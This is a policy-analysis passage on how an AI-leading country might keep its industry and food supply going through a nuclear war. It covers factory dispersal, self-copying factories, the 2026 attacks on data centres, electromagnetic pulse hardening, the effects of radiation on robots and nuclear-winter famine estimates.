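Shelters protect people but not factories, so a country that wants to protect its industry has to change where and how it makes things. Forum users who advocate absorbing a strike believe AI-controlled machines would let a country scatter its factories with little loss of efficiency.

### How few sites carry the output

Industry is an efficient target because it occupies little land. McNamara estimated in 1964 that 100 one-megaton warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry. Those warheads would have wrecked houses over about 15,000 square kilometres, or 0.07 per cent of the Soviet Union. The test case's 200 warheads, at 32 square kilometres each, would cover 6,400 square kilometres, also about 0.07 per cent of the land area of the United States. If American industry were spread evenly over the country, those 200 warheads would destroy less than a thousandth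 of it.

Industry clusters around ports, suppliers and skilled workers, and companies build large plants because one large plant is cheaper to run than several small ones. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study of nuclear war estimated that an attack on American oil refineries by ten Soviet missiles carrying 80 one-megaton warheads would destroy 64 per cent of the country's refining capacity.

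The table shows how the loss shrinks as a country divides one industry among more sites of equal size, spaced so that a warhead can wreck only one. The rival spreads its 200 warheads across them as evenly as it can. With the defence from the test case, each warhead has a 13 per cent chance of arriving, so 26 arrive on average. The figures are illustrative.

| Equal sites | Output lost with no defence | Output lost with the defence |
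|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 75% |
| 100 | 100% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.26% |

Heavy machine tools often survive when a factory roof falls on them, so the table overstates the lasting damage to some industries. It understates the damage to others, such as chipmaking, because dust and vibration could stop production at a chip plant well outside the area where buildings collapse.

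Industries also depend on one another. If a country had 1,000 steelworks and 20 chip plants, this attack could destroy 2.6 per cent of its steelmaking or 75 per cent of its chipmaking. A rival would choose the chip plants, and every factory that needed chips would run short once stocks were used up. Scattering the steelworks more widely would not prevent that shortage.

Dispersal could also make the human toll worse. A rival that found factories unrewarding to attack would have more warheads to aim at cities.

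### Factories that build factories

One forum user imagines an enemy with 1,000 warheads attacking a country with surface factories on every square kilometre. The warheads would cover about 0.35 per cent of the United States. No human workforce could build that many factories, so the proposal depends on machines that build more machines. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman described a similar machine economy, whose growth depends on how quickly it can copy all its components rather than on the number of human workers.

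The difficult part is copying *all* the components. A system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. A system with 100 per cent closure needs only raw materials and energy. One with 95 per cent closure by weight must import five tonnes of parts for every 100 tonnes of new factory.

A few kinds of product account for most of the difficulty:

- Microchips need extremely pure chemicals, and a modern one goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps in a building with almost no dust.
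- Bearings need hardened steel balls that are round to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre.
- Lubricants, insulation, solvents and catalysts each need their own chemical plant.
- Precision machine tools need other precision tools to make them, and instruments to check the result.

Measuring closure by weight makes the problem look smaller than it is, because chips weigh almost nothing and a robot can't move without them.

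The best-known design for a self-copying factory comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982). The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would build a copy of itself from local materials. The seed included 12 tonnes of paving robots and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots. The team asked whether such a factory could make every type of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A proper answer would have required a list of every screw, washer and wire in the factory, which the team did not have. Engineers working on lunar factories at the time generally thought one could make a little over 90 per cent of its own parts by weight, with Earth supplying the rest.

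The 100-tonne figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the team assumed this mass partly because NASA could plausibly launch it. Nobody had shown that a complete industrial system could weigh so little.

Other lunar designs start smaller because they attempt less. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne installation with a six-tonne chemical plant that would process 60 tonnes of material in three months, enough for a machine shop to copy the plant, the shop and an electromagnetic launcher. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment that people on Earth operate remotely. The equipment cannot fully copy itself at first and reaches full closure over about 20 years. By then the industry could weigh from 156 to 40,000 tonnes,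 depending on the assumptions.

Physical demonstrations are much more modest. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer first built in Britain in the 2000s, can print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Someone has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer.

A factory on Earth would have some advantages over one on the Moon, including water, air, carbon and an existing economy to trade with. The world economy already has complete closure, meaning that it makes everything it needs, but this takes billions of people and a vast number of specialised plants. How much an AI leader would gain from dispersing its industry depends on how small a closed system could be. If one region could make everything it needed, the country could have dozens of such regions, and each would survive the loss of the others. Every part of the country would still depend on a few sites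 if closure took the whole country.

Needing to import a few per cent of parts is not necessarily fatal, because a country could stockpile them. Ten thousand of the 100-tonne factories, at 95 per cent closure, would need 50,000 tonnes of imported parts, which would fit on one medium-sized cargo ship. The simple chips that control motors are cheap, and a country could store years' worth in many places. Stockpiling the chips that run advanced AI would be much harder, because they are expensive and go out of date quickly.

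### What factory robots can do now

Most industrial robots repeat a narrow task, typically welding, painting or carrying things along a path that an engineer has programmed. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, and more than half of that year's new ones went to China. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to assemble other robots for two decades, and they can run unattended for weeks. This automation has low closure because the plant still needs chips, bearings and steel from other companies.

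Humanoid robots are supposed to be more flexible. In 2025 the American company Figure tested its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and by its own account they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over 11 months. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that its humanoids would start sorting parts at a factory in Georgia in 2028. It expected them to begin assembling components around 2030.

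These jobs are a long way from fitting out a chip plant or repairing an unfamiliar machine in a damaged building. Better AI could close some of the gap quickly, because a software update can reach every robot at once. It would help less with weak hands, short battery life and poor touch sensors, and the country would still have to manufacture the robots.

### What dispersal has cost

Germany dispersed its industry under attack. In 1943 about half of its ball bearings came from one town, Schweinfurt, which American bombers raided in August and October. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that production there fell by 38 per cent after the first raid and by 67 per cent after the second. The Germans then moved machines to other towns, drew on stocks, bought bearings from Sweden and Switzerland, and redesigned equipment to use fewer of them. The postwar US Strategic Bombing Survey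 found no evidence that the attacks had measurably reduced essential war production.

Germany had four months to recover before the Americans returned in force. Nuclear retaliation might arrive within an hour, so a country would have to finish dispersing its industry before the war. Germany's dispersed plants also needed far more transport. Its aircraft industry split 27 main plants into more than 700 smaller ones, which had to send parts to one another by rail. When the Allies concentrated their bombing on the railways in late 1944, many factories that had never been bombed ran out of coal and components.

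The United States tried to disperse industry by persuasion. In August 1951 President Truman announced a policy of encouraging companies to build new defence plants away from likely targets, and officials advised a distance of ten miles or more. The government offered tax relief and favourable treatment in defence contracts. It also promised not to move industry between regions, a prospect that had worried members of Congress from the older manufacturing states. Companies moved mostly to suburbs they might have chosen anyway.

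The hydrogen bomb then undermined the ten-mile spacing rule. A 15-megaton bomb, the size of the largest American test in 1954, could wreck houses about 17 kilometres (just over ten miles) away. A 100-kiloton warhead could do the same damage only out to 3.2 kilometres, so ten miles would again be ample against it.

China went much further. From 1964, fearing war with the United States and later with the Soviet Union, Mao Zedong's government built steelworks, arms factories and railways in the mountains of the interior, in a programme called the Third Front. Planners ordered that factories be built close to mountains, dispersed and hidden, and some were put in caves. The programme took roughly two-fifths of state construction investment until 1980. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that China's industrial output was 10 to 15 per cent lower than it would have been without the Third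 Front. Many plants had poor roads, unreliable supplies and workshops spread along several valleys, and the government later closed or moved some of them.

AI would remove some of these costs. Robots don't need schools and hospitals in a remote valley, and good planning software could prevent some of the waste. But small plants would remain expensive. Chemical engineers use a rule of thumb that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, ten small plants cost about 2.5 times as much as one large plant with the same total capacity, and 100 cost about 6.3 times as much. The penalty would be smaller for factories that consist of many identical machines than for refineries or steelworks. It would be more than "a little inefficiency", though a country whose machines had made construction ten times cheaper could afford it.

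### Industry is becoming more concentrated

Commercial pressure works against dispersal. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processor chips, mostly in a few science parks in Taiwan. It is also building plants in the United States, but has planned at least six for a single site outside Phoenix, close enough together for one test-case warhead to wreck them all. South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel are the only other companies that make chips nearly as advanced.

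All three depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. It assembles them in Veldhoven, using mirrors and lasers from specialist German suppliers. Each machine has about 100,000 parts and weighs roughly 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed factory. An AI leader that wanted to disperse chipmaking would first have to reproduce ASML and its suppliers, which no country has managed, although China has been trying for years.

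Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations and long-distance lines, are another weak point. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. The United States imports about four-fifths of those it buys, often waits two to four years for delivery, and has only one domestic producer of the special steel for their cores. Automation looks more promising here, because a transformer is mostly steel, copper, insulation and oil, and winding one takes a lot of skilled labour. A country could also store spares, although utilities have been reluctant to pay for idle equipment.

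AI has itself become a cause of industrial concentration. Companies put huge numbers of chips on one campus because the chips constantly exchange data while training a model, and because power and cooling are easier to arrange for a single site. An AI campus announced for Abu Dhabi would use five gigawatts on 26 square kilometres. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. At that price, the campus would cost at least $250 billion, and a single 100-kiloton warhead could wreck nearly all of it.

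### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Much smaller weapons have already disabled data centres for months. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

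AWS had dispersed its equipment to withstand ordinary breakdowns. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explained that AWS divides each region into at least three physically separate availability zones (AZs) within 100 kilometres of each other. A region can survive the loss of one zone. The drones knocked out two of the three in the Emirates, and Bahrain lost a second zone in April. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that in September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of the Emirati zones, because the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Fire and the water used to fight it had added to the damage. After six months, AWS had restored only five services at each location,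 and well over a hundred at each were still disrupted.

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres in the autumn. On 9 October the Ukrainian arms company Fire Point said its drones had disabled several modules of Yandex's largest data centre, a 63-megawatt site south-west of Moscow, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Fire Point makes the drones, so it has an interest in the claim. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets* reported strikes that month on three Yandex sites, whose supercomputers used Nvidia chips that Russia would struggle to replace. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data centre owned by the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore operations there (NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)).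 Russia's Defence Ministry was still announcing such attacks in December, when CNews reported a drone strike on a site in Dnipro.

The Emirates have responded by reconsidering the Abu Dhabi campus. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of sites around the country, some perhaps underground or inside mountains (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first gigawatt is expected to stay where it is. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

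### What a backup restores

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, so it is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a paperback. A country could keep copies in hundreds of shelters to preserve whatever the model had learned about running a factory.

Data and AI models have to be copied to other sites before an attack. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS customers who stored their data only in Bahrain or the worst-hit Emirati zone lost it permanently. But each additional copy of a leading model gives a rival another chance to steal it, and the leader would lose its advantage if the rival succeeded.

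A saved AI model is useless without a computer to run it. A two-terabyte model would need at least 11 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, which might draw 15 to 20 kilowatts including cooling. A diesel generator could supply that, so a few copies could probably keep running in shelters after a very heavy attack and advise people on repairs, but they could not do the work of a national AI industry. If a country had a million such chips before the war and 100,000 afterwards, its AI could do only about a tenth as much, however many backups it had. The surviving chips would also need electricity and cooling, and software backups cannot replace destroyed electrical transformers or chip plants.

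When a Russian strike destroyed the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost's Kyiv data centre on 23 September, only about one customer in 20 was affected, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Scientific American*. The damage was limited because MiroHost had not only kept copies of its data but also reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over. An AI leader could do the same with spare data centres, at home or in allied countries. At $50 billion a gigawatt, a reserve a tenth the size of the Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $25 billion, and its owner would have to replace the chips every few years to keep up.

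## Keeping electronics working after electromagnetic pulse and fallout

Dispersing industry limits how much one blast can destroy, but it doesn't protect against a warhead that explodes in space, because the electromagnetic pulse hits sites across most of a continent at the same moment. An automated economy could suffer more than today's, because few people would know how to run a power station or a waterworks by hand. Fallout is a separate problem for the machines that would have to clear and rebuild the cities.

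### How one explosion makes three pulses

A nuclear explosion gives off a burst of gamma rays. If it happens above the atmosphere, the rays heading downwards travel freely until they meet denser air, about 20 to 40 kilometres up, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off radio waves. These waves are nearly all in step, so they add up to a very fast pulse called E1. Scattered gamma rays and neutrons produce a weaker pulse, E2. The slow pulse, E3, occurs as the expanding fireball pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside and the field then springs back, which drives currents through the ground and any long conductor connected to it.

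The table gives peak strengths at the worst-hit place on the ground. They come from *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019), a presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies.

| Pulse | Duration | Peak strength | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Peaks in billionths of a second, over within a millionth or so | 50,000 volts per metre | Circuits, short cables, insulators |
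| E2 | Up to about a second | 100 volts per metre | Wiring, much as nearby lightning does |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Long power lines and their transformers |

An E3 field of 40 volts per kilometre produces 8,000 volts along a 200-kilometre line. This drives a nearly steady current in one direction through grid transformers, which need alternating current. As *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impacts of GMD and EMP Events* (2021) explains, the steady current magnetises a transformer's core too strongly for half of each cycle. The transformer can then overheat, and it draws so much extra power to maintain its magnetic field that voltage across the grid may collapse.

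The EMP Commission, a panel set up by Congress, reported in its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) that an explosion 100 kilometres up would expose about four million square kilometres to the pulse. At 400 kilometres, the line of sight extends about 2,200 kilometres in every direction, so one explosion over Kansas would expose most of the contiguous United States. But the strongest E1 covers only a small part of the exposed area, and one explosion could not hit all of the country's 9,000 or more high-voltage substations at full strength, according to *Hardening the Power System from HEMP and IEMI*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*.

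E1 grows only slowly with a bomb's yield, because a strong pulse makes the air conduct electricity, which limits the pulse. E3 depends much more on yield. The test case's 100-kiloton warheads would therefore probably threaten electronics more than transformers.

### The tests of 1962

On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, about 300 street lights went out, burglar alarms rang and a telephone company's microwave link failed. The power grid kept working, but the field in Hawaii was only about a tenth of the worst case in the table, and the islands' power lines were too short for E3 to have much effect.

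On 22 October the Soviet Union exploded a 300-kiloton warhead 290 kilometres above Kazakhstan, then part of its own territory. Engineers had prepared a 570-kilometre overhead telephone line there to measure the effects. The pulse drove currents of more than 1,000 amps through the line and blew its fuses. It also shut down a buried power cable about 1,000 kilometres long, and a power station at Karaganda caught fire. The bomb had about a fifth of Starfish Prime's yield but did more damage because long lines ran beneath it.

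These tests show that the effect is real and that E3 can reach buried cables. They provide little evidence about how a modern grid would fare, because much of the equipment in 1962 used vacuum tubes and mechanical switches, which withstand surges far better than microchips do, and because all the surviving accounts are incomplete.

### Weeks or years without power

The EMP Commission tested modern equipment in a simulator, and every control system failed in some way. Some needed only a restart, some had burnt-out parts, and one showed a switch as on when it was off. Desktop computers and remote-control terminals were the most fragile. Electronic protective relays, which disconnect equipment during a fault, were the toughest of the electronic devices, and older electromechanical relays were immune. The Commission still expected E1 to disable enough relays to leave many transformers unprotected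 when E3 arrived. It thought restoring even a basic electricity supply could take many weeks, and more than a year in some places.

That forecast was expert judgement. The electricity industry's reliability body had told the Commission that no model could predict the result of so many failures at once. *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2018), a later Commission report, went further and described an "existential threat" from attacks combining EMP with other weapons. Peter Pry, a former Commission staff member, told Congress that a blackout of months or years could kill up to nine in ten Americans (Pry (2015), in *The EMP Threat*). That figure is an extreme case, since it requires relief efforts to fail almost everywhere for a very long time.

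EPRI (2019) reached a much milder conclusion after three years of laboratory tests and modelling. It judged that the combined pulses could black out a region but not the whole country, and would do minimal damage to large transformers. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large power cuts if utilities had installed protection against E1.

That proviso matters a great deal, because it means that EPRI's recovery times describe a protected grid, while the Commission described the grid as it was. Other assumptions also separate them:

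- EPRI modelled a single explosion, according to EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from the utilities' trade association. A rival with 200 warheads could use several.
- EPRI studied only the transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton warned that a real pulse "would hit everything", including power stations.
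- The Commission expected fuel deliveries, telephones and transport to fail along with the grid, and each failure to slow the repair of the others.

EPRI's members generate about 90 per cent of American electricity and would have to pay for any protection the government required, so they would benefit from a finding that a pulse would do little damage. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that the grid would lack effective protection if officials relied on EPRI's methods. The task force drew on a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry specialists, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019).

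EPRI probably has the better case on transformers. A solar storm in March 1989 drove currents much like those of E3 and collapsed Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds, cutting off six million people. But it damaged only a handful of transformers, and most customers had power again within nine hours. E3 can be much stronger than that storm, but it lasts minutes instead of hours, so transformers have less time to overheat. The two sides disagree less about E1 than their conclusions suggest. Both found that surges along cables are the main danger to control equipment, and both recommended protecting it.

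Work since 2024 has narrowed the dispute without settling it. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) describes a simulation that Sandia and Los Alamos National Laboratories are building with Texas A&M University and a federal power agency. They are building it, the paper explains, because the American grid's vulnerability "is not well known". *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026) estimates that a solar storm of the kind expected once in 250 years would cost the economy $2.07 billion a day in lost output. That is 2 or 3 per cent of daily American output and less than half the paper's figure for tornadoes. The estimate fits EPRI's view of E3, but a solar storm has no E1, so the estimate doesn't show what E1 would do to electronics.

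In Compliance Magazine's *A Cost-Effective Plan to Harden Existing Facilities* reports that the draft international standard doubles the worst-case peak E3 field. It adds that the field depends on how well the ground conducts, and could be more than ten times lower in many places.

The next table shows how much depends on the answer. Its figures are illustrative and assume that output stops completely wherever the power is off. The 70 per cent is the Commission's estimate of how much of the continental United States the damage might cover.

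| Blackout | Share of a year's output lost |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the economy for two weeks | 1% |
| 70% of the economy for three months | about 18% |
| 70% of the economy for a year | 70% |

Deaths are even harder to estimate. *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure* (Luzetsky, 2025) lists water treatment among the systems a pulse could disrupt, and cities can't go long without clean water. If a blackout killed 1 per cent of the population, 3.4 million people would die, more than the 2.6 million deaths from the 26 arriving warheads. EPRI's comparison with ordinary power cuts would also be too hopeful in a war, because utilities recover from storms by borrowing crews and parts from places the storm missed.

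### Protection is cheaper in a new building

A metal enclosure with no gaps keeps E1 out. Every 20 decibels of shielding cuts the field tenfold. The *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019) from CISA, the US government's infrastructure security agency, recommend at least 30 decibels at one of the higher levels of protection, which would reduce a field of 50,000 volts per metre to about 1,600. The American military standard for critical sites is about 80 decibels, which would reduce the same field to five.

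Cables that carry the surge inside undo this protection. The Commission calculated that a 200-foot network cable would pick up about seven times as much current as a 25-foot one. Surge arresters can divert the current to the ground, but ordinary lightning arresters may react too slowly for E1. The simplest solution is often to replace the cable with metal-free glass fibre, which picks up no current.

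Some equipment can do with less than military-grade protection. In *EMP HEMP Mitigation*, a talk for the telecommunications industry, Murch (2026) argued that companies can accept a short interruption as long as the equipment restarts. By that standard, a factory might shield its controllers but leave its lights and motors unshielded. According to the WBDG, an online building design guide, shielding can cover a whole building, a room or a single device.

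Estimates of the cost of protecting a building against E1 range from 3 to 10 per cent of the construction cost for a new building, and from 10 to more than 30 per cent for an existing one. Existing buildings cost more to protect because workers have to find and treat every opening, often while the building is in use. In a new building, welders can join the steel sheets before the inner walls go up, and designers can bring every pipe and cable in at one point.

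This difference favours an AI leader that is building fast. If its stock of factories doubled every year for three years, seven-eighths of them would be new, and it could protect those at the lower price. It would still have to maintain the protection, because door seals corrode and drilling one hole for a new cable can ruin a shield. Robots could inspect and test thousands of buildings more cheaply than people could, but the owners would have to keep paying for this even in years without an attack.

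Protecting the existing grid would not be very expensive either. The Commission estimated that hardening the relays and sensors that protect the main transmission equipment would cost $250 million to $500 million in 2007 dollars. That is roughly $400 million to $800 million today, or the price of six to eleven ground-based missile interceptors. Estimates for the whole grid and other critical infrastructure range from $5 billion to $50 billion. Even the highest is a twentieth of the cost of sheltering everyone. Protecting electronics therefore looks like one of the best bargains in the programme, and it doesn't depend on any advance in AI.

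### Restarting a dead grid

Protection does not have to prevent a blackout if engineers can restart the grid afterwards. Most large power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and safety systems, so a "black start" begins with a generator that can start alone, usually a hydroelectric plant or a small diesel or gas unit. Operators use it to power a line to a larger station and then connect customers in small steps. Supply and demand have to match at every step, or the frequency drifts and the grid shuts down again.

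After an ordinary blackout, operators can usually restore power by working inwards from neighbouring areas that still have it, but a pulse might leave no such areas. The Commission also found that most substations had batteries that lasted about eight hours and only about 5 per cent had their own generators, so the equipment needed for a restart could lose power on the first day. It recommended adding black-start generators with fuel on site and dividing the eastern grid into parts that could run separately.

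AI could help restore the grid, because few people now know how to do it without computers. Software could work out the order of reconnection in seconds, and robots could go to unstaffed substations to close switches. But the software needs data on which lines and breakers still work, so the sensors and communications have to survive too. A country would also need spare transformers, because new ones take a long time to arrive, and spares for the electronics it failed to protect, preferably stored unplugged in metal boxes.

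The robots would probably do better than the grid because they are compact and contain little wiring. When the Commission exposed 37 cars to simulated pulses, only three stopped while running, and all three could be driven again after a restart. Those cars dated from 2002 or earlier and had fewer chips than a modern robot. A robot plugged into a charger would be at greater risk because the power line would carry a surge into it.

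### What radiation does to chips and robots

Machines can withstand a larger dose of radiation from fallout than people can. Spacecraft engineers expect ordinary commercial chips to start failing after between 20 and a few hundred grays, at least five times the dose that would kill half of untreated people. They expect chips hardened for space or nuclear work to survive 1,000 grays or more. Radiation causes electric charge to build up in a chip's insulating layers until its transistors no longer switch properly. The smallest modern transistors resist this fairly well, but a robot also needs memory, cameras and power regulators, and often one of those fails first.

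In the earlier fallout example, two weeks outdoors gave a dose of about ten grays. That would kill nearly any person but probably disable few robots. At a place with ten times as much fallout, the dose would be 100 grays, and many unhardened robots could fail. If they waited two days before going in, they would absorb only about 22 grays over the rest of the two weeks. A country could therefore use mostly commercial parts in its robots and save hardened parts for the worst places, which would be few after air bursts.

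Experience at nuclear accidents is less encouraging. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, Soviet authorities needed to clear radioactive graphite from the roofs beside the reactor. A West German robot called Joker failed soon after it started work. A Soviet machine built by designers of the country's lunar rovers did better, but soldiers had to finish the job. More than 3,000 of them took turns shovelling debris, many for only a minute or two.

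Robots at Fukushima, where three reactors melted down in 2011, often failed for reasons other than radiation. One called Quince was stranded inside a reactor building when its communication cable snagged. In 2017, debris jammed the tracks of a scorpion-shaped robot sent to look under the reactor in the same building. Radiation did stop a cleaning robot there that year. Its camera picture went dark after about two hours, in a place where the operator initially estimated the dose at 650 sieverts an hour, and the robot's design limit was 1,000 sieverts in total. (For gamma rays, a sievert is about the same as a gray.)

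Radiation dose rates from fallout would be far lower than those inside a melted reactor. In the earlier example, the dose rate after two days was 0.03 grays an hour. For robots rebuilding a bombed city, rubble, blocked stairs and lost radio contact would probably be bigger obstacles than radiation. Better AI could help a robot find its way without a cable or an operator, but it could not free a jammed track.

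### Losing satellites in low orbit

A high-altitude nuclear explosion harms satellites in two ways. *Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures* (2025) describes how it emits X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, which can damage satellites in direct view. The explosion also releases huge numbers of electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field can trap in a belt. Satellites in low orbit receive an additional radiation dose each time they pass through this belt.

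Some of the electrons trapped after Starfish Prime remained for years. At least six satellites failed in the months after the test, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test, stopped responding to commands that November, after Soviet tests had added to the radiation. In 2001 the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated that even a 10- to 20-kiloton explosion at the right height could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks or months. Each of the test case's warheads would be several times more powerful than that.

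An AI leader's interceptors would be in low orbit, like Starlink's satellites. Hardening 100,000 of them would add to their cost, and the argument that defence could become cheaper than offence relies heavily on cheap electronics. The leader could launch replacements, but they would also degrade quickly until the radiation belt weakened. The rival would lose its own low-orbit satellites, which might deter it in a small crisis but probably wouldn't after its cities or missile bases had been hit.

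Navigation satellites such as GPS would be more likely to survive than low-orbit satellites, because they orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, where natural radiation is intense and designers allow for it. CISA advises organisations to avoid low-orbit services and consider satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. But sending a robot a command through a geostationary satellite and getting a response takes about half a second, which makes it hard to guide a mechanical arm remotely. These satellites also have far less capacity than a network like Starlink. Robots that carried their own maps and AI, and communicated by short-range radio and buried fibre, could keep working after the low-orbit satellites failed. Each robot would need a more powerful computer, which would make it more expensive and use more of the chips that would be hardest to replace after an attack.

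## Feeding the survivors through a nuclear winter

People who survived the explosions and the blackout would need food, perhaps through several years in which very little grew. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities could ruin a country's harvest even if no warhead landed within a thousand kilometres of its farms.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across many square kilometres. If they merge, the heat can drive smoke up in a tall column. The harm depends largely on how high the smoke goes. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, but almost no rain falls in the stratosphere, which begins about seven kilometres up at the poles and up to 20 at the equator, so smoke that gets there can last for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher. The National Academies'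 *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how smoke from Australian wildfires rose this way from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020.

Winds in the stratosphere would carry the soot around the world. The ground would be colder and get less sunlight and rain, and crops would ripen late or die of frost. Missile defence prevents fires only in the cities it protects.

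Farming might not return to normal when the sky cleared, because hot soot also destroys ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) draws on simulations in which the largest war eventually destroys about 75 per cent of the world's ozone. Soot shades the ground at first, but six to ten years after the war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics exceeds 35, where anything above 11 counts as extreme. Nobody has yet quantified the effect on crops.

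### What the famine estimates assume

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University published the best-known estimate of the famine a nuclear winter would cause. The researchers ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, then fed the temperatures, rainfall and sunlight it produced into models of the main grain crops, soybeans and ocean fisheries. From these they estimated the calories available in each country in the second year, by which time they assumed people would have eaten all the stored food.

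| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) | Change in US food supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 | +71% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 | about 0 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 | −33% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 | −60% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 | −79% |
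| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 | −99% |

The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last involves the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. Cropland cools by 1.5°C in the smallest case and by almost 15°C in the largest, and calories from the world's main crops fall by 7 per cent and about 90 per cent respectively.

The last two columns assume that people eat half the grain now fed to animals and that all international food trade stops. Under these assumptions, the United States gains food in the smallest war because it now feeds a great deal of grain to livestock and exports much of the rest.

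The estimates depend heavily on the assumption about trade. The same team calculated that if trade stopped in a normal year, without any soot, roughly 350 million people would be without food, about 5 per cent of the world's population. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, because the calculation for a normal year does not divert animal feed to people. If countries shared food equally, households wasted none and people ate all the animal feed, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The estimate for the same amount of soot without trade was 2.5 billion people without food.

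The figures could also be too low because they leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light. But they also leave out farmers switching crops and new kinds of food, and including these would lower the figures. The estimates are most useful for showing who would be short of food if governments did little except close their borders.

### The dispute over how high the smoke rises

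All these results assume a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would get there. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated how fire would spread after an explosion over a city and how the smoke would rise. They concluded that a war between India and Pakistan was very unlikely to cool the world much. Scientists at Rutgers and the University of Colorado replied that the simulation used an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city.

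Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the split to the scientists' employers. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a nuclear first strike credible, and complains that they don't work with their civilian colleagues. He accepts that the uncertainties are real. The split is also less neat than he suggests. In 2020 modellers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that weaker fires, whose smoke rose only two to four kilometres, had negligible effects on climate, but that the effects grew as hotter fires sent more smoke higher. This result could support either side, depending on how intensely one expects cities to burn.

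Evidence from real fires is limited. Smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, high enough to matter for the climate. The Nagasaki fire covered only about a quarter as much area as the Hiroshima fire, perhaps because there was less to burn and hills shielded part of the city. Collapsed buildings may also burn more slowly than standing ones.

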